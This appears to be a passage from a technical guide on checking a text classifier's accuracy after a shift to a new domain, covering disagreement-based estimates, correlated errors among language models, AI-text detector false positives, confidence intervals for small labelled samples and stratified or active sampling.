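An analyst with only one classifier can retrain it from a different random starting point and count how often the two copies disagree. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2021 that this disagreement rate closely matches the error rate on new data from the source domain, provided that the copies are well calibrated as a group. For example, of the documents that 90% of copies label A, 90% must belong to A. On those documents, a randomly chosen copy is wrong 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), which is also how often two randomly chosen copies disagree (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

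Copies trained on the same emails can all learn to rely on bluntness, and would then hardly disagree about the forum. Disagreement can also understate a severe failure, because two copies that are each wrong about most articles must both be wrong about some of them, and they agree on those. Verma's fake-news classifier wrongly flagged 77% of genuine articles on new topics and was wrong about 68% of all articles. Two copies with that false-positive rate could disagree on at most 41% of the articles.

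*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses a large collection of neural networks and doesn't require calibration. Earlier work had found that when many networks are tested on two datasets, their accuracy on the second often follows a straight line when plotted against their accuracy on the first. Baek and colleagues found that when this happens, the agreement between pairs of networks follows almost the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require target labels, so an analyst can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy.

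The line is straighter after a probit transformation, which converts each percentage to the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose the line for agreement is 0.8 times the transformed source figure, minus 0.2. The company's 95% accuracy on emails corresponds to 1.645 standard deviations. Applying the line gives 1.116, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 87% on the forum.

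In their tests, which were mostly on images, the estimates were off by no more than about 2 percentage points on average where the pattern held. When accuracy didn't follow a straight line, neither did agreement. For example, on images of tissue from different hospitals, a line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% in agreement. An analyst can therefore get some warning that the method won't work by checking how well a line fits agreement. But the match between the two lines has been observed, not fully explained, and it held only for neural networks.

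*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests the method on language models that start from the same pretrained network and are then trained a little further. Such copies may differ too little for the method to work, so the study varied one thing at a time: the random starting values of the final layer, the order of the training examples, or the examples used to train each copy. The table shows the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the true score.

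| What differs between copies | Sentence pairs, new source | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values of the final layer | 11.7% | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| Order of training examples | 15.4% | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| Choice of training examples | 15.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |

Of the three tasks, only the sentence-pair task, deciding whether one sentence implies another, involves classification, and it had the largest error for copies with different final layers. For the other two kinds of copy, agreement dropped too little in the new domain. The method works only if networks agree less where they are less accurate, but two networks that each label 95% of the forum posts A must agree on at least 90% of them.

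### Models trained to find errors

Other methods train additional models to find a classifier's mistakes. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that starts with a group of models trained on the source data. It marks a target document as an error if too few of the models agree with the classifier. It then gives each marked document a label different from the classifier's, such as the one most of the models predicted, and trains a new group on the source data and these documents. The new group may disagree with the classifier about more documents, so the method repeats these steps. The estimated accuracy is the share of target documents left unmarked at the end.

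This works only if the models are usually right where the classifier is right and keep disagreeing with it about the documents already marked. On the classifier's remaining mistakes, they must either be right or give varied answers. Chen and colleagues warn that the method overestimates accuracy if the models make the same mistakes as the classifier. They report better estimates than earlier methods on 59 tasks, including sentiment classification. On the forum, the method could work if some of the models relied on descriptions of faults. If they all relied on bluntness, the first round would mark almost no documents, and later rounds would have too few to use.

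Yao and Koller (2023), in *Predicting generalization performance with correctness discriminators*, train a second model, a discriminator, to predict from an input and the first model's output whether that output is correct. The first model makes few mistakes on its training data by the end of training, so they collect wrong outputs from earlier stages. They train five discriminators. The share of outputs that all five label correct is the lower estimate of accuracy, and the share that at least one labels correct is the upper estimate.

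They tested this mainly on models that translate sentences into formal queries or other symbolic representations. These are the results for discriminators based on RoBERTa, compared with two confidence-based estimates:

| Test | True accuracy | Discriminators' range | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, new combinations of familiar words | 91.4% | 90.2–92.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
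| TOPv2, a domain with little training data | 73.0% | 62.4–82.3% | 85.9% | 66.0% |
| CFQ, first split | 57.8% | 54.6–65.0% | 82.5% | 73.0% |
| CFQ, second split | 22.9% | 23.4–35.3% | 74.0% | 56.9% |

In the cases where the first model failed most, the discriminators' estimates were much closer to the true figure than average confidence was, although their last range narrowly missed it. The method assumes that the signs of an error are the same in the new domain. It may also work better for these tasks than for ordinary classification, because a long formal query can contain visible mistakes. A label such as "complaint" contains none, so the discriminator would have to determine whether the post is a complaint. If it was trained on the same emails as the classifier, it could make the same mistake.

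### Different language models, same mistakes

The company might instead ask several language models from different developers to label the posts. These models differ more in their training than retrained copies of one model do, but their errors still overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. In a task with only two classes, two models that are both wrong about a post always give it the same label.

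Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a group of models provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority label from 100 people, and calculated the effective number of independent votes as:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

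Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. For nine models, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would provide only about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right for 90.9% of them. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right for 99.99%. Every model was wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Just over half of the wrong answers on these items were "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of the whole sample. The models therefore tended to err towards the same label, and the same kind of failure would make classifiers agree that a forum is full of complaints when it isn't. Kohli deliberately included many items on which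 people disagreed, so agreement between models may be more reliable on easier texts.

Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the questions, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a statistical model that allowed for correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

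Some evidence suggests that agreement can be a sign of correctness. Tan and colleagues took questions on which one model kept repeating a wrong answer, and found that a larger model from another developer made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them. They also detected these repeated errors better when they trained a detector on the internal states of both models. Their questions had many possible wrong answers, though, which makes two mistaken models more likely to give different answers.

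Choosing models from different families may help less than it seems to. Gorbett and colleagues show that the rate at which two models both accept a false claim is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The same formula gives the rate at which two classifiers both flag a post that isn't a complaint. For one method of reading models' judgements from their internal states, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

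Suppose each of two classifiers wrongly flags 10% of the posts that aren't complaints. If the correlation between their errors on these posts is 0.36, both flag 4.2% of them, and if it is 0.26, both flag 3.3%. If each wrongly flags 90%, both flag 84% at a correlation of 0.36 and 83% at 0.26. Two classifiers that flag nearly everything therefore share most of their false alarms, even if they come from different families.

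### A test on hate speech

A classifier can also get worse by training on its own confident answers. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) trained the language model BERT to recognise hate speech in one of three datasets of social media posts (Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain), then applied it to another. The datasets differ in how researchers collected the posts and in what counts as hate. They had BERT label posts from the new dataset, trained it on those it had labelled with at least 85% confidence, and repeated this for up to six rounds. They also had LLaMA-3, a larger language model, classify the same posts directly. They compared all the methods by ROC-AUC, using held-out human labels.

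| Trained on → tested on | BERT | BERT after learning from its own labels | LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson → HatEval | 0.704 | 0.635 | 0.799 |
| Davidson → HateXplain | 0.690 | 0.715 | 0.877 |
| HatEval → Davidson | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.945 |
| HatEval → HateXplain | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.877 |
| HateXplain → Davidson | 0.612 | 0.585 | 0.945 |
| HateXplain → HatEval | 0.655 | 0.573 | 0.799 |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.647 | 0.874 |

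The scores after moving from HatEval didn't change because BERT was never confident enough to select any posts. In the other four cases, the average score fell from 0.665 to 0.627. BERT learned nothing new about the target posts from its own labels, and the wrong ones became part of its training data.

A second model did help. When BERT trained on its own labels for only the posts where it and LLaMA-3 agreed most closely, its average rose to 0.778. Training on LLaMA-3's confident labels raised it to 0.861. But the three datasets are older than LLaMA-3, so its training data may have included some of the posts and their labels.

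Even when LLaMA-3 was confident, 7.3% of its labels were wrong on Davidson, 24.2% on HatEval and 35.2% on HateXplain. On HateXplain, 99% of the mistakes were harmless posts that it had labelled hateful. It ranked the posts there well (ROC-AUC 0.877), but its labels would greatly exaggerate the amount of hate speech. Shubeli and colleagues warn that agreement between BERT and a language model is not evidence that a decision is correct.

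Selecting posts by classifier disagreement found errors more often than selecting them at random. LLaMA-3's label was wrong for 39.7% of the posts selected because it and BERT disagreed most, compared with 25.5% of randomly selected posts.

The choice of second model also made a large difference. OLMo-7B, another open language model, did about as well as LLaMA-3, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.873. The smaller OLMo-1B scored only 0.654, below BERT's original average, and 41% of its confident labels were wrong. Shubeli and colleagues could tell the strong models from the weak one because they had human labels for the target posts.

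## What can be checked before anyone labels the new documents?

Before anyone labels a forum post, the company can test whether the posts differ from its emails. It can also test the classifier on documents whose class it already knows without labeling them. A bad result can show that the classifier is failing, but a good result is harder to interpret because these documents may be easier to classify than the posts.

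### Tests for a difference between domains

A two-sample test calculates how surprising the difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same distribution. Documents have too many features to compare directly, so an analyst first reduces each one to a few numbers. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of doing this on images, and using the classifier's output probabilities worked best overall.

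One common test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two sets of documents in the share scoring below any given value. In the company's case, 77% of the emails have a complaint score below 0.5, compared with 5% of the posts, so the largest gap is at least 72 percentage points. With 1,000 emails and 10,000 posts, a gap of about 4.5 points would be significant at the usual 5% level. The test therefore detects a shift, but it can't distinguish a forum full of complaints from a classifier that misreads blunt posts.

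The analyst can also train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell emails from posts, using half of each collection for training and the rest for testing. If it does clearly better than guessing, the collections differ.

Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, tried to predict accuracy from this kind of difference. They converted the domain classifier's error rate ε into a distance, 1 − 2ε, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Using 23 collections of reviews, they fitted lines relating this distance to the drop in a sentiment classifier's accuracy, then predicted the drop for a collection left out of the fit. The predictions were off by 2.5 percentage points on average, versus 5.2 for a baseline that always predicted the average drop.

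They then added one tag to the start of every source review and a different tag to every target review. The tags had nothing to do with sentiment, but they let the domain classifier separate the collections perfectly, so every distance became 1 and the predictions were no better than the baseline. Emails and forum posts naturally contain similar tags, such as greetings, signatures and usernames.

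Rabanser and colleagues also found harmless shifts. In one test, the source images showed objects from one side and the target images showed the same objects from the other. Their methods detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the target images. They also found a significant difference between the standard training and test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes leaned slightly further to the right in the training set. To find out whether a shift was harmful, they took the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigned to the target and compared the original classifier's answers with the correct labels. This step needs labels, but the company could still use the same ranking to choose which posts to read first.

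If a test finds no difference, the sample may be too small. With 100 target images, the best method Rabanser and colleagues tested detected only 47% of the shifts they simulated. And no comparison of texts can detect a shift in which only the correct labels change.

### Documents with known origins

Sometimes a document's origin is enough to determine its class. Hardly anyone could have used AI to write an essay in 2020, so a detector of AI-written text that flags such an essay is almost certainly wrong.

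Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, used this fact to test seven detectors. They collected 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. None of the TOEFL essays was later than 2020. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written but only 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had more predictable wording than the rest. Someone who ran these detectors on the TOEFL essays without knowing their dates could easily have concluded that most were AI-written.

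The samples were small, and the two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as first language. Later studies found that the error rate depends heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 openly available detectors on 104,752 documents that non-native writers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. The share flagged as AI-written ranged from 0.0% for one detector to 100.0% for another. They used a cut-off of 0.5 for every detector, and other cut-offs would give different rates.

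Documents with known labels can also be evidence that a change in a classifier's output reflects a real change in the documents. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. The detector GPTZero flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of the people who applied before ChatGPT was available, and another detector, Pangram, flagged at least one for 0.3%. The researchers found no sign of more errors for international applicants, although an earlier version of GPTZero was among the seven detectors that Liang and colleagues had tested. In the 2025 round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay for 56% of applicants. False alarms at the old rate would account for less than one percentage point of that 56%.

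This is a good test because the old and new essays were for the same programme and mostly answered the same questions, but it assumes that people's own writing hasn't changed in a way that confuses the detector. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 306 research abstracts from 2013–15, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023–25 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's rate for the recent abstracts was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues don't count these as false positives, because some of the abstracts' writers may have used AI, and we can't tell from the old abstracts how many did.

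### Why the test needs both classes

A detector that labels every text "human" has a false-positive rate of 0%. The detector with a 0.0% false-positive rate in the study by Park and colleagues might be excellent or flag almost nothing. The study included no AI-written texts, so its data can't show which. Isley and colleagues likewise say they can't estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed in their data.

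Testing only AI-written texts has the opposite problem, because it can't show how often a detector flags human text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that the detector Originality.ai caught more AI-written text but also flagged more human text.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the web pages that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero on known human and AI-written texts before using them on pages of unknown origin. Both detectors correctly classified all 200 human texts, which dated from before 2022, and all the AI-written texts. With no errors in 200 human texts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate is about 1.5%, and the rate could be higher for other kinds of page.

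The two classes should also match in everything except what the classifier is meant to detect. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, took 72 abstracts published by 2021 and had two AI models write new abstracts from the same titles and journal names. A detector can't do well on such pairs just by recognising the subject or format.

The company could also look for forum posts with known origins. Posts by customers who later got a refund for a fault are probably complaints, while announcements by the company's own staff are not. But if staff write politely and the classifier relies on bluntness, it will label their announcements correctly and still mislabel blunt customer posts that aren't complaints. Short answers in a how-to section, such as "Hold the button for ten seconds", would be a better test.

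### Edits with a predictable effect

Staff can also edit a post in a way that should either change its class or leave it the same. Take the simplified classifier from earlier, which gives bluntness five times as much weight as a description of a fault:

| Post | Correct class | Complaint score |
|---|---|---|
| "Hinge broke in a week. Fix it." | A | 95% |
| "Hinge still fine after ten years. Buy it." | B | 88% |
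| "I'm sorry to say that the hinge broke within a week." | A | 12% |

The first edit removes the complaint but keeps the tone, so the label should change, yet it doesn't. The second edit softens the tone but keeps the complaint, so the label should stay the same, yet it changes.

Testing a classifier with edits that should leave the class unchanged is not enough by itself, because the classifier can give the same wrong label before and after an edit. Park and colleagues ran AI-text detectors on human-written documents and on versions corrected by a human editor. Editing lowered the false-positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%, so both were responding to style. A third detector, Log-rank, wrongly flagged virtually every document both before and after editing.

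The tester also has to know how an edit affects the correct label. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the average share flagged as AI-written fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. This is a clear failure, since the detectors flagged fewer essays after an AI had edited them. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. Liang and colleagues treat this as more evidence that the detectors penalise simple wording, and it probably is, but ChatGPT had partly written those essays, so "AI-written" was no longer clearly wrong.

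### Planted documents

A planted document is one that someone writes for the test, in the target domain's format, and runs through the classifier with the real documents. Planted documents are most useful for the class that the classifier rarely predicts, because the collection may contain few or no examples of it.

The result depends on what the tester plants. Karr and colleagues had the AI model Gemini produce three new versions of each abstract from 2013–15. These are the shares that the detectors failed to flag:

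| How Gemini produced the abstract | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a new one from the article | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| Rewrote the original, with the article for context | 19.9% | 54.6% |
| Rewrote the original without the article | 35.6% | 62.4% |

Someone who planted only the first kind would conclude that Pangram catches nearly all AI-written abstracts. Pangram missed more than a third of the last kind, rewritten abstracts, although people may disagree about whether those count as AI-written. Testers who write their own examples are likely to choose clear cases, which makes a classifier look better than it is.

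### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers with several labelled datasets can simulate a move to a new domain by holding out each dataset in turn, training the classifier on the rest, and testing it on the one held out. Shen and colleagues did this with topics.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared this with ordinary cross-validation, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The classifiers detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to get around an AI model's safety rules. In ordinary cross-validation, the developer randomly splits all the documents into equal parts (five in this study) and tests on each part after training on the others. Prompts from the same dataset therefore end up in both training and testing.

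The classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets. The chance that a malicious prompt scored lower than a harmless one therefore rose from about 0.4% to 8.8%. Accuracy also varied widely across the held-out datasets, from 43% to nearly 100%.

A low score on any held-out dataset is a warning, especially if that dataset resembles the target domain. High scores on all of them are reassuring only if the datasets differ from one another as much as the target differs from them. Fomin notes that when the datasets were built in similar ways, the test understates how much performance drops in real use. Each round trains a new classifier, so the results describe the training method, not the classifier the company is using.

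The company has only its emails, but it could treat the emails about each product line as a separate dataset. This would show whether the classifier depends on the names of particular products. It wouldn't show whether the classifier relies on bluntness if complaints were blunt and other emails polite in every product line.

### Twenty planted posts

The company can use planted posts to test the classifier directly on the forum's format. Suppose staff write 20 blunt posts that are clearly not complaints, such as tips and answers to questions. If the false-positive rate is still 5%, the classifier should label about one of them a complaint. At that rate, it would label four or more as complaints less than 2% of the time if errors are independent.

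If the classifier labels 18 of them complaints, the company has strong evidence that it fails on posts of this kind. Most of the other 9,500 posts it labelled complaints could still be complaints, because failing to recognise class B would cause few errors on a forum with hardly any class B posts. But the company could no longer use the classifier's output as evidence that most of them are complaints.

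If the classifier labels all 20 correctly, its false-positive rate on such posts could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The larger uncertainty is whether customers write posts like these. Staff can't imitate a kind of post they haven't thought of, such as a sarcastic compliment or a running joke among regular users. If they had written 20 polite posts instead, a classifier that relied on bluntness would have labelled them all correctly while mislabelling thousands of real ones.

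## How should a small annotated test set be drawn and read?

The company can find out which explanation is right by having staff label 20 random forum posts and compare their labels with the classifier's. If nearly all posts on the forum are complaints, the classifier is 95% accurate and should get about 19 of the 20 right. If only 10% are complaints and it flags almost everything, it is 15% accurate and should get about 3 right.

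A sample of 20 posts is very likely to distinguish a classifier with 15% accuracy from one with 95% accuracy. The first would get 10 or more posts right in only about 1 in 4,000 such samples, and the second would get 10 or fewer right in about 1 in 100 million.

These figures hold only for a random sample. Staff should number all 10,000 posts and have a computer pick 20 at random. The newest posts, the most popular ones or the results of a search might contain many more complaints than the rest. Staff should label the posts without seeing the classifier's answers. The calculations below assume that the staff's labels are correct.

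Choosing whole threads is another mistake, because posts in the same thread resemble each other and the classifier tends to get them all right or all wrong. Kohli's formula for the number of independent votes also applies here. If the correlation between errors within a thread is 0.3, ten posts from one thread count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7 independent posts, and a hundred posts from ten threads count as about 27.

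### How precise is the estimate?

Twenty labels can separate 15% from 95%, but they can't measure accuracy precisely. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook version relies on the normal distribution. For a share p of correct answers among n documents, it is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

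This works well for thousands of documents but badly for a few dozen. If all 20 answers are correct, the interval has zero width, as though 20 posts had proved that the classifier never makes mistakes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data. With 100 test items, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is, with z = 1.96:

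(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Correct answers | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | −1% to 31% | 5% to 36% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 82% to 98% | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% |

The Wilson intervals for 3 and 19 correct answers out of 20 are far apart, so 20 posts are enough to choose between the company's two explanations. But 45 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with an accuracy of either 80% or 90%. Telling these apart takes roughly 100 labels. If the true accuracy is 90%, the interval from 100 labels has about an 80% chance of excluding 80%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many labels.

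Arawjo (2026) also studied small test sets in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, and warns against using another popular method, the bootstrap, for fewer than 100 items. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the labelled documents, so it can't account for kinds of error missing from the original sample. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That is a sensible limit for measuring accuracy, although ten labels can reveal a very large failure.

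*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a language model that sorts the Reserve Bank of Australia's notes on its conversations with businesses into 14 topics, paragraph by paragraph. For each topic, the researchers read ten random paragraphs that the model had assigned with a probability above 90%. All ten were correct for "wages", but only three for "financing conditions". The Wilson interval for three out of ten runs from 11% to 60%, so the model's probabilities for that topic were much too high. For "wages", the interval runs from 72% to 100%, so the probabilities could have been too high there too.

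The labels should come from people, even if a language model could produce thousands more. Arawjo found that statistical tests on a language model's raw scores give too many false positives, even when the model agrees closely with human raters. Prediction-powered inference can correct for this, but it also needs some human labels.

### A rare class

A sample can give a good estimate of overall accuracy and still provide little information about a rare class. Suppose staff check 100 posts that the classifier labelled A and find none that belong to B. If 3% of all such posts were B, a sample of 100 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). The 95% upper limit on the share of B is therefore about 3%. Among a million posts labelled A, as many as 30,000 could belong to B.

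Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, examines this problem in searches for documents relevant to a lawsuit. If a small sample of the rejected documents contains no relevant ones, the estimated recall is 100%. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own search a perverse incentive to check fewer documents, since a smaller sample is less likely to include a relevant document they missed.

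In one of Webber's examples, a search returns 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and misses another 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it rejects, so its true recall is 25%. An evaluator who checks 100 documents from each group will, on average, estimate recall at 31%. The average is too high because samples that happen to contain few of the missed documents give very high estimates. About one sample in 20 would contain none, and the evaluator would then estimate recall at 100%.

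*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of companies that sell document-search services to lawyers, describes a related mistake. Vendors often advertise a "margin of error of ±5%", which just means a random sample of 385 documents. That margin is right for a simple proportion, such as the share of all documents that are relevant, but not for recall, which depends only on the relevant documents in the sample. If 5% of the collection is relevant, a sample of 385 includes about 19 relevant documents, and an estimated recall of 50% has a margin of about ±22 percentage points.

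### Sampling each predicted class separately

Staff can get more examples of a rare class by sampling separately from the documents the classifier labelled A and those it labelled B. This is stratified sampling, which divides a collection into groups and draws a random sample from each.

Suppose the classifier sorts a million documents, labelling 950,000 of them A and 50,000 B. Staff check 100 from each group and find that 10 of those labelled A and 80 of those labelled B really belong to B.

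| | Classifier assigned A | Classifier assigned B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Checked by staff | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Truly B in the sample | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Estimated number truly B | 95,000 | 40,000 | 135,000 |
| Estimated number classified correctly | 855,000 | 40,000 | 895,000 |

The estimated prevalence of B is 13.5%, well above its predicted share of 5%. The classifier's accuracy is 89.5%, and it is right about 80% of the documents it labels B. But its recall for B is only about 30%, meaning it finds 40,000 of the 135,000 B documents.

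If staff ignored the sizes of the groups, they would get very different estimates. In the raw sample, 90 of 200 documents belong to B, for an estimated prevalence of 45%, and the classifier found 80 of those 90, for an estimated recall of 89%. The estimates differ because each checked document from the first group represents 9,500 others, while each one from the second represents only 500.

Recall also can't be calculated group by group and then averaged. Among documents the classifier labelled B, recall for B is 100% by definition, and among those it labelled A, it is 0%. Weighting these by group size gives 5%, which is just the predicted share of B. Staff have to estimate the counts first and then divide. The same applies to F1, although the paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia defines its weighted F1 as an average of the scores in each group.

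The recall estimate of 30% is still rough. The Wilson interval for 10 out of 100 is about 5.5% to 17.4%, so between 52,000 and 166,000 of the documents labelled A could belong to B. Even if exactly 40,000 of the documents labelled B do belong to B, recall could be anywhere from 19% to 43%.

Staff should divide their labels between the groups according to what they want to measure. For overall accuracy, they should sample in proportion to group size, checking 190 documents the classifier labelled A and 10 it labelled B. This gives a margin of error of about 4.2 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for the equal split. For precision on class B, they need to check many documents labelled B. For recall, most of the uncertainty comes from the B documents among those labelled A. Webber found that using 80% of the labels on rejected documents gave nearly the narrowest recall intervals in a range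 of simulated searches, but made the estimate of precision less certain.

An interval for recall also needs its own method, because recall is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. Webber recommends generating many plausible counts of relevant documents for each group, calculating recall for each pair of counts, and taking the middle 95% of the results. The usual normal interval can be badly wrong. For one team in a 2009 evaluation of legal searches, its upper limit was 107%, while Webber's method gave an interval of 45% to 93%.

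Staff can also group paragraphs by the classifier's score. At a threshold of 0.9, the Reserve Bank's model labelled only about 7% of paragraphs as being about wages, so a random sample of 600 would contain about 42 such paragraphs. The researchers instead drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten score ranges and weighted the results. In a simulation with 1,000 repeats, this reduced the spread of their recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. Such a large gain depends on the scores being informative. In both the simulation and the notes, paragraphs with low scores were very rarely about wages.

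### Why not label only the uncertain posts?

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) points out that having people check only the posts where the classifier was unsure makes it look worse than it is, because uncertain cases tend to be harder than average.

For near-uniform predictions, the greater danger is the opposite one, that the classifier is confident but wrong. Researchers call such cases "unknown unknowns", and *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) argues that methods designed to find uncertain cases cannot discover them. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) gives the example of an image classifier trained on light-furred cats and dark-furred dogs. The classifier confidently labels light-furred dogs as cats, so checking only its least confident answers could miss every one of these errors.

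Labelling only the texts the classifier was unsure about would also have failed for Shen and colleagues' detector of machine-written text. That check would have covered 60 texts and missed all of the roughly 3,000 errors the detector made with near certainty.

Staff can label a larger share of the uncertain posts if they still choose at random, know each post's chance of selection, and correct for it. Suppose the classifier is unsure about 200 of the 10,000 posts, and staff label 50 of those and 50 of the remaining 9,800. They find 25 errors in the first group and 5 in the second, a raw error rate of 30%. But each labeled post in the first group represents 4 posts and each in the second represents 196, so the estimated number of errors is 25 × 4 + 5 × 196 = 1,080, or 10.8% of all posts.

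Kossen and colleagues extend this idea by choosing test items one at a time. After each label, they update a second model that predicts where the classifier is likely to be wrong, and make those items more likely to be chosen next. A weighting formula removes the bias this selection introduces. They generally advise against using the classifier's own uncertainty as the only guide, since the second model's predictions can then never differ from the classifier's. A model of a different type, or one that also learns from the new labels, is more likely to find items that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) adds predictions from another model to reduce the estimate's uncertainty further while keeping the estimate unbiased.

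Targeted sampling can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but the reduction depends on how well the chosen signal predicts errors. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) grouped items and gave those that looked likely to be errors a higher chance of selection. With 100 labels on images of handwritten digits, their estimate was as precise as one from a random sample about nine times as large. With 500 labels on credit records, it matched a random sample only 1.4 times as large. On a breast cancer dataset, favoring likely errors without grouping did slightly worse than random sampling.

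*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends dividing labels between groups in proportion to their size. Neyman allocation instead gives more labels to groups where results vary more. It is better in theory, but it can make the estimate much less precise if the analyst guesses wrongly which groups those are. None of the paper's six datasets was text, and its classifiers were not tested in a new domain. On the forum, confidence may be a poor guide to errors, so a complicated scheme could easily do worse than a simple one.

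A targeted sample is still useful for studying particular kinds of error, but not for estimating how common they are. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand people from long conversations, therefore keeps two samples apart. Its proportional sample contains only 40 messages that a model can't interpret without remembering earlier conversations. An automatic search of 11,581 other messages found 364 more that could be scored. These are enough to compare models, but the share of such messages has to be estimated from the proportional sample. The search results also needed checking, because 72 of the 97 messages marked most confidently as depending on distant memories needed nothing beyond the current conversation.

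### What the pattern of errors means

Labelled posts can also show why the classifier puts nearly everything in one class. Staff should compare its recall and false-positive rate on the posts with those on the emails, and check whether true complaints still score higher than other posts and whether the errors cluster in one part of the forum.

| Pattern in the labels | Likely explanation | What to do |
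|---|---|---|
| Nearly all posts labelled A are complaints, and the error rates for both classes are close to those on the emails | The class mix really has changed | Keep the classifier, and repeat the check if the forum changes |
| Many posts labelled A are not complaints, but complaints still get higher scores than other posts | The threshold is in the wrong place | Choose a new threshold with some of the labels and test it on others |
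| Many posts labelled A are not complaints, and both classes get similar scores | The classifier has lost its ability to rank posts | Train a new classifier on forum posts, try a different one, or have people classify the posts |
| The classifier works for some classes or kinds of post and fails for others | A mixture of success and failure | Report results for each group, and use the classifier only where it works |

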